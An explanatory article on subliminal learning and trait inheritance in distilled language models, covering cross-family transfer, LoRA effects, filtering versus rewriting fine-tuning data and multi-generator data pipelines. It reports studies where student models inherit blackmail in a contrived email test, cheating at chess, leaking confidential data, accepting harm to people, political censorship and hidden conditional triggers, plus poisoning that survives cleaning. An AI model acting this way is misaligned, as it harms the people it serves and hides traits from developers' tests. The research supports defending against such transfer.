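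A trait can pass between models that don't share starting weights. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, when chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. But the effect is small. Those students were only 14% of the total, and their median gain was 2.5 points. The largest gain was 18.9 points, compared with 98.9 between identical Pythia models. Starting weights also don't explain the whole pattern, because in OLMo, sharing the training text helped more than sharing the initial weights.

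These are small base models, and the Pythia students showed the strongest transfer between models only after long training that also damaged their general use of language. Experiments on larger assistant models found even less transfer between families. Liu and colleagues trained students from three families on numbers from malicious generators. A Qwen generator made 45.2% of a Qwen student's answers malicious, but under 0.5% of a Llama or Gemma student's. No pair from different families exceeded 1%. A Llama generator made only 0.8% of the Llama student's answers malicious, so that student's low scores with other generators are little evidence that family matters. The Gemma results are more informative, because a Gemma generator made 8.2% of a Gemma student's answers malicious.

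If a developer's student model descends from Qwen, a Qwen generator therefore carries the highest risk of subliminal learning. Using a generator from another family removes most of that risk, but the student can still learn from brand names, tone and other visible hints in the text.

Tang and colleagues also found that passing on a trait and acquiring one are separate abilities. Reversing the roles of two models could change the amount of transfer considerably. Some versions of the same model, saved at different points in its initial training, worked well as generators but poorly as students. So if a developer trains a generator on its own output and finds no inherited trait, the data may still be unsafe for another model.

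### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. B is then 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, so at rank r = 8 they have only 65,536 trainable numbers between them. The constant α scales what is added to W₀.

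Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank fine-tuning. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found the same, and concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

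Lawrence Feng replied first in a post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, and then with colleagues in the longer paper. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one in this setup. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak in the middle vanished and the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer.

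The effect was missing under full fine-tuning largely because there was too little data. With 25,800 number sequences from a generator that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Extra passes over the same data didn't substitute for more sequences. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

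The trait also transferred under plain gradient descent, without an adaptive optimiser, once the student had 100,000 different examples. Tang and colleagues independently observed transfer in Pythia using full fine-tuning combined with plain gradient descent. The claim that LoRA causes the effect is therefore wrong, although LoRA makes it appear with much less data.

Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student shows a trait can depend on the system prompt. They trained a student on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A trait could therefore stay hidden in tests and appear when a customer uses a different system prompt, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues'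 results don't contradict this finding, because they tested their students with the same default prompt that they had used in training.

Sampling can also hide a trait. In one full fine-tuning run in Feng's post, cats almost never appeared in the student's sampled answers for the first thousand steps, while the probability it assigned to "cat" rose steadily.

### Why restraining the student can backfire

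Regularisation methods limit how freely a model can change to fit its training data. They can strengthen the transfer of a trait, although developers might expect them to keep stray traits out. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, students with LoRA ranks of 128 and 256 barely acquired the cat preference from 10,000 examples. With a standard penalty on large weight changes, the same students acquired it about as strongly as an unpenalised student at rank 8, or more so. Phantom transfer also grew stronger with such penalties.

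They suggest this happens because a liking for cats is a simple change that accounts for small irregularities across the whole dataset, whereas memorising individual sequences takes many separate changes. A penalty, a low rank and a larger number of different examples all discourage memorisation. This remains a hypothesis, and more complicated traits may need higher ranks. But a developer can't assume a dataset is safe just because it did no harm under one training set-up, and buying more data from the same generator may strengthen the traits a model picks up from it.

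A penalty aimed at one trait can reduce how much of it the student picks up. Liu and colleagues tracked each student's movement along the direction associated with a known trait and penalised the student only when it left a narrow range. Malicious answers from a Qwen student fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the number task. Finding the direction requires knowing the trait in advance, so a developer can't use this method against an unknown trait.

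### From favourite animals to skills and cheating

A fondness for owls is harmless, and a simple system prompt can produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits also pass to the trained model.

The researchers first trained a Qwen generator to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer general instructions and removed any answers related to counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of the remaining answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%. When the researchers applied LoRA only to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, the student reached 59.8%. A Nemotron student from Nvidia gained nothing from the Qwen data, although it could learn the task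 well from direct examples.

In the experiment with the most worrying result, the researchers steered a generator to cheat against a chess program, for instance by overwriting the board position, and had it write number sequences. Student models trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Numbers from generators steered in random directions had no such effect.

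Conditional behaviour also passed from generator to student. One generator answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on number sequences it wrote answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others, so a test that used no women's names would have missed the behaviour.

These results also show that a single steering vector can't reproduce everything the student learned. In the hardest task, the generator learned to predict the output of a small random network that turned four numbers into four others. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the generator's. A steering vector trained directly on the task did as well as the student on familiar inputs. When the researchers shifted every input by half a unit, the vector's figure fell to 11%, while the student's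 fell only to 29%.

### Training on probabilities

In the random-network and chess experiments, and for the main French result, students trained on the generator's 32 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. When the student in the random-network task trained on ordinary text instead, it learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers explained none of the variation. The French habit did pass through sampled text, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%.

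The probabilities also cover tokens that the generator never wrote, and Tang and colleagues showed that these can reveal its preferences. They used on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text, and screened that text for any mention of the favoured animal, a bear. The generator still placed bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between identical models.

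Using a generator from a different model family offers less protection when the student trains on the generator's probabilities. The preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Pythia and OLMo families and from two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the other model than from a generator built on its own base. The two models need compatible tokenisers, because the student has to match probabilities token by token. Most developers who buy answers from a commercial model never see its probabilities. A developer who runs an open generator and trains on its probabilities has to check the likely tokens it didn't choose as well as the text it wrote.

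## Removing an inherited trait by filtering or rewriting the data

A developer who discovers an unwanted trait in a student model can change the training data and train again. The usual method is filtering, which deletes the examples that show or suggest the trait. Rewriting keeps every prompt but replaces some of the answers with another generator's. Filtering works well when the trait comes from a batch of obviously bad examples. For several inherited traits, however, deleting a few hundred examples had almost no effect, while replacing the answers to the same prompts removed most or all of the trait.

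### Flag, delete, retrain

In most filters, the developer writes a description of the trait and a scoring guide, and a judge model uses them to score each training example. The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples, trains a new student on the rest and measures the trait again. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used a scale from −5 to +5. When the trait was a habit of telling people that their feelings are valid, a reply that prominently did so scored +5, and one that dealt only with the facts of the situation scored −5. They instructed the judge to ignore the topic and look for anything in the style of the reply that might encourage the habit indirectly.

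Rosser and Lee tested the procedure on data where they knew which examples were bad, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. A student trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time on a set of general questions. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then picked 6,000 examples for deletion, including 5,837 of the bad ones. A student trained on the remaining data gave no misaligned answers. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate only to 13.9%.

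They then tested filtering on real fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples from the Olmo 3 set. They studied seven habits, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, presenting both sides of a question and refusing harmful requests. They scored the examples with the judge and with several methods that use a model's activations or gradients. For each habit, they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of examples, and later 25%, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Refusal was the only habit that filtering clearly changed. About 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet after they deleted 10% of the data, the student used the phrase as often as before.

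These habits may not have come from the fine-tuning data. A student trained only on coding problems also leaned liberal and presented both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had learned an assistant's habits during an earlier training stage, which already included instruction data, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Filtering helped somewhat more when they started with a version of Olmo from before that stage. Because they trained their students with a lightweight method and 1% of the data, only 49% of the students' answers passed as usable replies from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model.

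A fair test of filtering against an inherited trait therefore needs evidence that the student got the trait from its generator.

### Three traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a reason to look for such traits in fine-tuning data. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the team compared two Gemini base models given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the production versions, which had gone through further training. The two groups scored similarly on tests of misaligned choices, needless refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The team doesn't claim that this finding holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

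In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that deleting the SFT examples that show these traits often fails to remove them from the model, which is unexpected if SFT produces them. The team investigated why, using three traits that Gemini shows after SFT.

To measure negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, or doubt that the year is really 2026, they sent 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model expressed doubt in its reasoning or its reply. For blackmail, they modified a well-known Anthropic test in which a model handling a company's email finds evidence of an affair and can use it as leverage. The researchers call this scenario highly contrived, so its blackmail rates are useful for comparing students but are weak evidence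 of how often Gemini would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

### Swapping answers between two pipelines

The team traced the traits by comparing Gemini 3 Flash's training pipeline, which produces them, with Olmo 3's, which doesn't. The pipelines differ in the base model, the SFT prompts and the answers, and the team swapped these parts to see which one each trait came from.

The study drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and built four training sets that differed only in their answers. One set kept Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The other three held new answers, one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The study then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

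The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed both date confusion and blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's original answers did not. The two students had the same base model and prompts, so the answers must have caused the difference. With the students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers included, a generator with more of a trait still tended to produce a student with more of it.

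However, the match was loose. Generators scored higher than their students on date confusion and lower on blackmail, so a developer who tests only the generator may underestimate how often the student blackmails.

Olmo almost never mentioned the opportunity for blackmail in its reasoning, so it may avoid blackmail because it isn't capable enough to see the opportunity. That explanation is weaker for the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers. This student noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students, and when it did notice, it blackmailed least often.

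Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and then hardly depended on which generator answered them. The base model also seemed to matter, because Gemini trained on Olmo's data still showed more negative emotion than Olmo trained on the same data. The team didn't establish whether Gemini's prompts leave room for negative emotion or whether Gemini's answers to them sound frustrated. Either way, a developer can't assume that changing the generator will remove every trait.

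### Deleting a prompt or replacing its answer

The team next mixed the two sets at random, using Gemini's answer for some prompts and Olmo's for the rest. Date confusion rose gradually as Gemini's share grew. The blackmail results were noisier, but a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed enough to produce the behavior. The gradual rise suggests that the traits depend on something spread over many examples, since a few decisive examples would have made the scores jump.

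Random mixing doesn't show which examples matter most, so the researchers had a judge group the prompts by features of either model's answer. The judge found 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, 540 where it involved roleplay, 210 where it was a refusal, and 2,327 where it mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. A fifth group held 89 refusals to prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts. For most groups, the researchers trained four students, replacing or deleting the group within a set that otherwise came from one source. The table gives the results for date confusion after changing the date prompts and for blackmail after changing the roleplay prompts, and both traits showed the same pattern.

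| Answers to all other prompts | Change to the selected prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Use Olmo's answers | Gone |
| Gemini | Delete the prompts | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo | Use Gemini's answers | Present |
| Olmo | Delete the prompts | Still absent |

The answers to 5% to 7% of the prompts could produce the trait or remove it, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

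A version of the gardening example suggests why. Suppose the company deletes every reply about feeding plants because they recommend the fertiliser. Customers will still ask the student how to feed their roses, and it will have to answer based on the generator's remaining replies. If those are enthusiastic about bought products, the student may recommend fertiliser anyway. Another generator's replies about feeding plants would give it something else to imitate.

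Google DeepMind's researchers describe this as related behaviour filling the gap left by the removed data. They think Gemini blackmails in the test largely because it is inclined to play roles, and that a student model that inherits this inclination will blackmail too. Date confusion comes most strongly from answers about dates, but it is also consistent with the rest of Gemini's writing, so it returns even when those answers are removed.

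None of the other groups affected date confusion more than their size would predict. Almost all of them affected blackmail, especially when the team added a few Gemini answers to a set otherwise written by Olmo. Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to raise it. Many parts of Gemini's output can therefore encourage blackmail, yet Olmo's answers to the roleplay prompts suppressed it even though Gemini still wrote nearly everything else. The most likely reason is that Olmo's answers taught the student another way to behave in a role, in addition to removing a cause of blackmail.

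The team presents these results as preliminary. They come from one set of 10,000 prompts, and all the replacement answers in these targeted tests came from Olmo. The researchers also didn't swap answers in Gemini's own SFT data, as a developer repairing a production model would have to do.

### Seven explanations

The team began with seven explanations for why filtering fails, and the results make some of them much less likely.

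| Explanation | How the trait would survive filtering | Standing after the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | The filter misses mild examples, and the student develops a stronger form of the trait from them | Possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated text passes the trait between models with the same starting weights | Weakened |
| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it has read about Gemini | Weakened in its simplest form |
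| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still suit an assistant with the trait, so the student becomes that assistant | Possible |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the tested situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Weakened for dates and blackmail |
| Odd prompts | Some prompts distort the student no matter which model answers them | Weakened for dates and blackmail |
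| Fixed by pretraining | The base model would show the trait after any SFT | Weakened for dates and blackmail |

The explanations in the last three rows are less likely because changing only the answers changed two of the traits. Subliminal learning is doubtful because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, and transfer between such models is usually too weak to explain effects this large. The three traits also responded differently to the same changes, which would be odd if the student had learned to behave like Gemini in every respect.

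The two remaining explanations are mild examples of the trait that the filter missed and a persona that the model infers from the fine-tuning answers. A stricter filter should help a good deal if mild examples are the whole cause, but very little if ordinary answers also point to the same kind of assistant.

### The same effect in open models

An open replication tested a stricter filter. The researcher used downloadable models and published the code and trained weights, so others can repeat the work without access to Gemini's training pipeline. The training sets used 20,000 prompts in the same proportions as Olmo's SFT data. In each experiment, the generator and student came from different model families, which largely rules out subliminal learning. The researcher trained the students with LoRA for one pass at a high learning rate.

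The first trait was negative emotion. Gemma 3 27B was the generator, and the base version of Qwen3.5 9B was the student. A judge rated the emotion in each training example, and the researcher deleted the 1,011 examples that scored at least 1 out of 10. The student still averaged 0.68 for negative emotion when a tester kept telling it that it was wrong. Deleting every example flagged in any of three separate passes by the judge removed 1,988 examples and brought the average to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both averages were higher than that of a control student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B.

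Of the 977 extra examples that the stricter filter caught, 93% scored 2 or lower in every pass. The judge was therefore already catching borderline cases, yet the student still inherited the trait from the answers it kept. This suggests that better judging would not easily remove the cause, although the judge may have missed hints that don't look like emotion. The inherited trait was also much milder than the original, with most of the student's emotional replies scoring between 1 and 4.

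The replication also tested whether the student had become negative because it identified itself as Gemma. Deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it remained just as negative.

In the blackmail experiment, the generator was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of Anthropic's test. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had already trained as an assistant. After training on Gemma's answers, the student's blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%, with a range of 21% to 31% across three training runs. The increase appeared almost entirely in the version of the test where the model's assigned goal conflicts with its employer's plans.

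The researcher then selected the 844 prompts related to roleplay, 4.2% of the set. Deleting them left the blackmail rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from Qwen3.5 9B cut the rate to 8.7%, which removed about four fifths of the increase. The result supports the Gemini finding with a different generator, student and source of replacement answers. However, the rate was still higher than Nemotron's starting rate of 4.7% and Qwen's rate of 2.0%.

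The third trait was political censorship. Qwen3.5 9B denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward, even though a judge had first removed everything sensitive about China from the data. The judge found only 4 such examples among the 20,000, so filtering by topic removed almost nothing. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content in the data may pass on the censorship.

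The set had so few relevant prompts that there was also almost nothing to rewrite, so the researcher wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when Qwen answered the new prompts, and fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 27B answered them honestly. This repair is less surprising than the one for blackmail, because the new answers dealt directly with the subject of the test. It also doesn't show whether the student would be honest about political subjects that the 660 prompts didn't cover.

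### When the trait did not pass

Some of the transfers failed. The base version of Qwen3.5 9B was trained on the same kind of Gemma answers as Nemotron, but blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. In one run it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal. Llama 3.2 3B blackmailed in at most 3% of runs, but this shows little, because the model was too small to handle the scenario. Nearly half its outputs broke down into gibberish or stray formatting.

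The replication couldn't study date confusion because a search of eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models found no case of it in their summaries of documents dated 2026. Newer Gemini models, which the researcher expected to show the trait, also showed no cases, so the test may have been too weak to find it.

In a similar experiment, the interpretability company CTGT trained GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that GPT-OSS did not become censored. The company points out that the two models had different starting weights and that the data contained nothing sensitive about China.

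But the Llama student also had different starting weights from its generator, and it became censored even though its data contained almost nothing on the subject. GPT-OSS had already been trained as an assistant, whereas the Llama student was a base model with few established behaviors, and CTGT used a different training method. Either difference could explain why the results differed. Earlier assistant training isn't reliable protection, though, since Nemotron had it and still learned to blackmail.

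Given these cases, the replication is better evidence for the effect of rewriting than for how often traits pass to a student. It tested each repair with one student and one replacement generator, and it used LoRA throughout, so full fine-tuning might give different rates.

Generating the negative-emotion set with Gemma 3 27B cost about $3 for 3 million input tokens and 18 million output tokens, and training the student for one pass cost $30. Judging the examples cost extra. At the same average length and price, new answers to 844 prompts would cost about 13 cents. Nearly all the cost of rewriting therefore comes from finding the right prompts and training another student to check the result.

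### Paraphrasing keeps the trait

An alternative that seems cheaper is to have a second model reword the suspect answers. This keeps the original generator's content and, the evidence suggests, much of the trait.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-32B to be more willing to accept a risk of harm to people in order to meet a business goal, and another to be less willing. Both versions then answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly. A filter for harmful content would have found nothing obvious to remove. Tang and Yen measured harm avoidance, the share of test scenarios in which a model gives up its goal to avoid a stated risk to people. A Qwen2.5 7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after training on the cautious version's answers, and in 31.0% after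 training on the other version's.

Three other models then paraphrased all the answers. In each of the nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the student trained on the cautious generator's answers still avoided harm more often. The choice of paraphraser also affected the student's behavior. When the original answers came from ordinary Qwen3-32B, paraphrasing by IBM's Granite raised the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance by 18.6 points over the untrained model, while paraphrasing by Ministral lowered it by 14.5 points. A developer who uses a paraphraser adds a second generator, whose traits also need checking.

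Replacing the answers worked better. Tang and Yen replaced increasing shares of the harm-accepting version's answers with answers from ordinary Qwen3-32B. The Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance was 31.0% with none replaced, 39.3% with a quarter, 47.4% with half and 45.6% with all, so half was enough for this student. A Granite student needed three quarters. Accuracy on unseen questions didn't change significantly in either case.

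Part of the trait lay in individual word choices. At about 2% of positions in an answer, the two versions of the generator would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When the researchers left those positions out of the training loss, the gap between the two students shrank by 29% for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite. After Qwen2.5 paraphrased the answers, about two thirds of these words were still in positions where they distinguished the generators. Leaving them out of training is much more precise than deleting whole answers, but it requires a second version of the generator with the opposite leaning, which few developers will have. The effect was also weaker and less regular when Tang and Yen repeated the main experiment with generators based on a Mistral model.

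Records of an AI agent's actions present the same problem. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools, some with harmful steps. In one, an agent analysing students' work slowed down another program to free up processing power. Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test runs before training on the records and in 24.9% afterwards. Deleting the harmful steps before training lowered the rate only to 24.6%. Training on new records, written from the start to show harmless behaviour, gave a rate of 15.5% when Gemini wrote them and 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

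Rewriting the records from scratch therefore helped, while cutting out steps did not, though even the harmless records more than doubled the rate of leaking. The experiment used one student model and one version of the test prompt, and its records omitted the written reasoning that real agents usually produce. Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that deliberate poisoning can also survive data cleaning.

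### Choosing which prompts to rewrite

The important prompts are hard to find because they need not resemble the trait. Developers worried about blackmail would naturally search for threats and secrets, but few would think to search for roleplay. The team at Google DeepMind chose most of its prompt groups by guessing, and found the WildGuardMix group only after an experiment that swapped the answers in each part of Olmo's data separately. Checking each guess took at least one more training run.

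Developers can use gradients to look for harmless-looking examples that push the model the same way as plainly bad ones. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, which would cost about $16 at $2 per GPU-hour. Deleting the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe answers reduced the success of an automated attack on the students' safeguards by up to 22% and worked better than filtering with a judge. The deleted examples included failed attempts to use tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a judge looking for unsafe content would have little reason to flag.

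This seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's poor results with gradients, but refusal was the one habit they could filter, and resistance to such attacks depends heavily on refusal. The method may work less well for other traits. It also needs samples of the unwanted behaviour to compare against, and Reddy and colleagues found that gradients from one model don't always help trace another model's responses. They deleted the examples they found, so an obvious next experiment would be to have a clean generator answer those prompts again instead.

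A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a model should first check whether the generator caused it. This takes perhaps 10,000 prompts, each answered by both the current generator and a model that scores low for the trait. If students trained on the two sets of answers show the trait equally, as with negative emotion in Gemini, rewriting is unlikely to help, and the cause is probably the prompts or the base model.

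If the students differ, the first answers to rewrite are those to prompts that put the model in a situation like the one where the trait appears. For date confusion these were prompts about dates, and for blackmail they were prompts that asked the model to play a role. It makes sense to include prompts whose current answers look harmless, because the student has to learn from the new answers what to do in that kind of situation. Where the data contains hardly any such prompts, as with China, the developer can write several hundred. If the first guess fails, swapping the answers in one part of the dataset at a time should show where to look next.

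All of this requires a second generator and a test showing that it doesn't have the trait. A developer who hasn't yet noticed the trait can't choose the prompts, and can only decide in advance how much of the data any one generator should write.

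## What changes when several models write the data

How far a committee dilutes one member's traits depends on how it combines the answers. Researchers built most published designs to raise benchmark scores and didn't check for inherited traits. The evidence on quality is therefore much better than the evidence on traits, which comes mainly from one direct comparison, a few experiments on mixed data and simple arithmetic.

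### Routing each prompt to one member

A split committee can assign its prompts at random or use a router, a small model that predicts, before any member has written an answer, whose answer would teach the student most. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a router, PerSyn, which chose among 19 generators for general instructions and 15 for mathematics.

To train the router, they took 2,500 prompts with answers from every generator and scored each answer:

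score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × learnability

Quality is the rating from a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or, in mathematics, whether the final result is correct. Learnability is the average log-probability that the student gives to the answer's tokens, so it is high for text close to what the student would write itself. The router learned from pairs of scored answers to predict the better generator from the prompt alone. Only the chosen generator then had to answer each prompt. On general instructions, students trained this way scored within 0.7 points of students trained on the answers with the highest actual scores.

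The researchers tested five students with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on six benchmarks. On average, the students scored 2.7 to 5.6 points higher with PerSyn than with the strongest generator alone. But when the researchers picked one well-matched generator for each student and task, PerSyn's lead shrank to between 0.9 and 1.8 points, so roughly half to three quarters of the gain came from avoiding an unsuitable generator.

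Some of the remaining lead came from hard problems. The router sent few mathematics prompts to models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1. When Zhang and colleagues reassigned those prompts to Qwen2.5-Math 7B, that model solved only 7.4% of them, and the student's average score fell by 1.3%.

The learnability score makes inherited traits more likely because it favours models related to the student. With Qwen2.5 3B as the student, the router sent more of the general prompts to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the same model, than to any of the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-weight versions. Subliminal learning is strongest between models this closely related. A developer could exclude the student's own family from the candidates, though this might reduce quality somewhat.

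### Selecting or merging finished answers

*Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared selecting and merging committees with a random split, using the same student and about 66,000 prompts.

In the merging method, Mixture of Agents Alignment, four open models (WizardLM-2 8x22B, Qwen2 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B) each draft an answer. A fifth, Qwen1.5 110B, reads the drafts and writes the final version. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the answers of the student, Llama 3.1 8B, to those of an older GPT-4 model.

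| Data used to train the student | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22.3% | 19.5% |
| Split: one of the five models, chosen at random, answers each prompt | 25.3% | 26.4% |
| All five models' answers kept | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Selecting: a reward model keeps the best of five answers | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| Merging: one model combines four drafts | 43.8% | 40.8% |

Keeping all five answers gave the student five times as much data as the random split but hardly improved it further. Variety alone helped little here, but selecting and merging answers helped a lot. The merged data also produced a better student on these two tests than data from any one of the open models or from GPT-4o, whereas the random split produced a worse student than GPT-4o's data alone. Merging can also improve the strongest of the models that contribute answers. Gemma 2 9B scored 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2 before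 training and 54.2% after training on answers that it had merged from its own drafts and those of two weaker models.

These tests measure how highly a GPT-4 judge rates an answer. The Llama student's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 66.7% to 57.9% after training on the merged data. The higher win rates that Wang, Xie and colleagues give in their abstract, 57.2% and 48.3%, include the effect of a later round of preference training.

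Merging answers in this way dilutes traits less than one might expect from the number of models. Qwen1.5 110B wrote every final answer, so its habits of wording could appear throughout the dataset, along with whatever content it kept from the drafts. In Tang and Yen's paraphrasing experiments, the choice of paraphraser changed how willing a student was to accept harm, which suggests that the final writer's influence matters. A developer who merges answers should test the merging model at least as carefully as the models that write drafts.

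### Merging one step at a time

Merging finished answers works badly for long reasoning. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative, CoRD, in which the generators build each solution together.

At each step, three generators read the problem and the reasoning so far, and each proposes what should come next. A scoring model then estimates how well each proposal leads toward the known correct answer. If that answer consists of the tokens a₁ to a_M, the score is

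S = exp[(1/M) Σ log p(aₘ | reasoning so far, earlier answer tokens)]

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the scoring model gives to the answer's tokens. A higher score means the reasoning makes the correct answer easier to predict. CoRD keeps the four best partial solutions and extends each in the next round, so a line of reasoning can continue after a step that looks unpromising.

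The generators were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. The Qwen model was also the main student. For comparison, Yun and colleagues ran each method with QwQ-32B alone, sampling it at three levels of randomness. The training set had 817 mathematics problems, and the tests came from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Method and generators | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
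|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 71.6% | 53.8% |
| Selecting, QwQ-32B only | 74.2% | 62.7% |
| Selecting, three generators | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Merging afterwards, QwQ-32B only | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Merging afterwards, three generators | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| Merging by step, QwQ-32B only | 75.8% | 64.4% |
| Merging by step, three generators | 79.6% | 70.2% |

For this student, selecting from attempts by three generators was no better than selecting from several attempts by one. A smaller Llama student did worse with three, scoring 41.3% on AIME 2024 compared with 48.5% with one. The extra generators helped only when they could build on one another's steps, and the main student then scored higher than all three.

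Merging the models' solutions afterwards severely hurt the student's performance, even though 91% of the merged solutions reached the right answer. The merging model, GPT-5 mini, had to combine nearly 30,000 tokens of reasoning, and it reduced them to short summaries that left out the checking and backtracking the student needed to learn. Using a stronger merging model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, raised the student's scores only to 17.3% and 12.9%. Merging probably worked in Mixture of Agents Alignment because the chat answers there were far shorter.

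The choice of scoring model mattered even more than the number of generators. The main experiment used QwQ-32B. When the researchers replaced it with the weakest of the three generators, the student's scores fell to 68.5% and 53.2%, slightly below where they had started.

The members also contributed unevenly. QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek-trained model supplied most of the early steps, while Phi-4's share grew toward the end. If Phi-4 had a habit that showed mainly in its conclusions, the other two generators would do little to dilute it.

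### One source against four

Schaffelder and Gatt's *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* is the most direct test of how several sources change a student's behaviour. They took about 13,500 training prompts from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 prompts with answers written by people. In the single-source sets, a Llama 3.1 model answered all the prompts. In the four-source sets, they divided the prompts randomly into quarters. Llama answered one quarter, and three models from other developers answered one each.

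They repeated this with generators of three sizes:

| Size | Llama generator | Other generators |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Falcon3 10B |
| Medium | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Large, Command R+ |
| Large | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |

The students were Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on data from small generators, and Llama 3.1 70B, trained on data from all three sizes of generator. The comparisons also included the original models without fine-tuning and students trained on Dolly's human answers.

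One of the main measures was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(token)]

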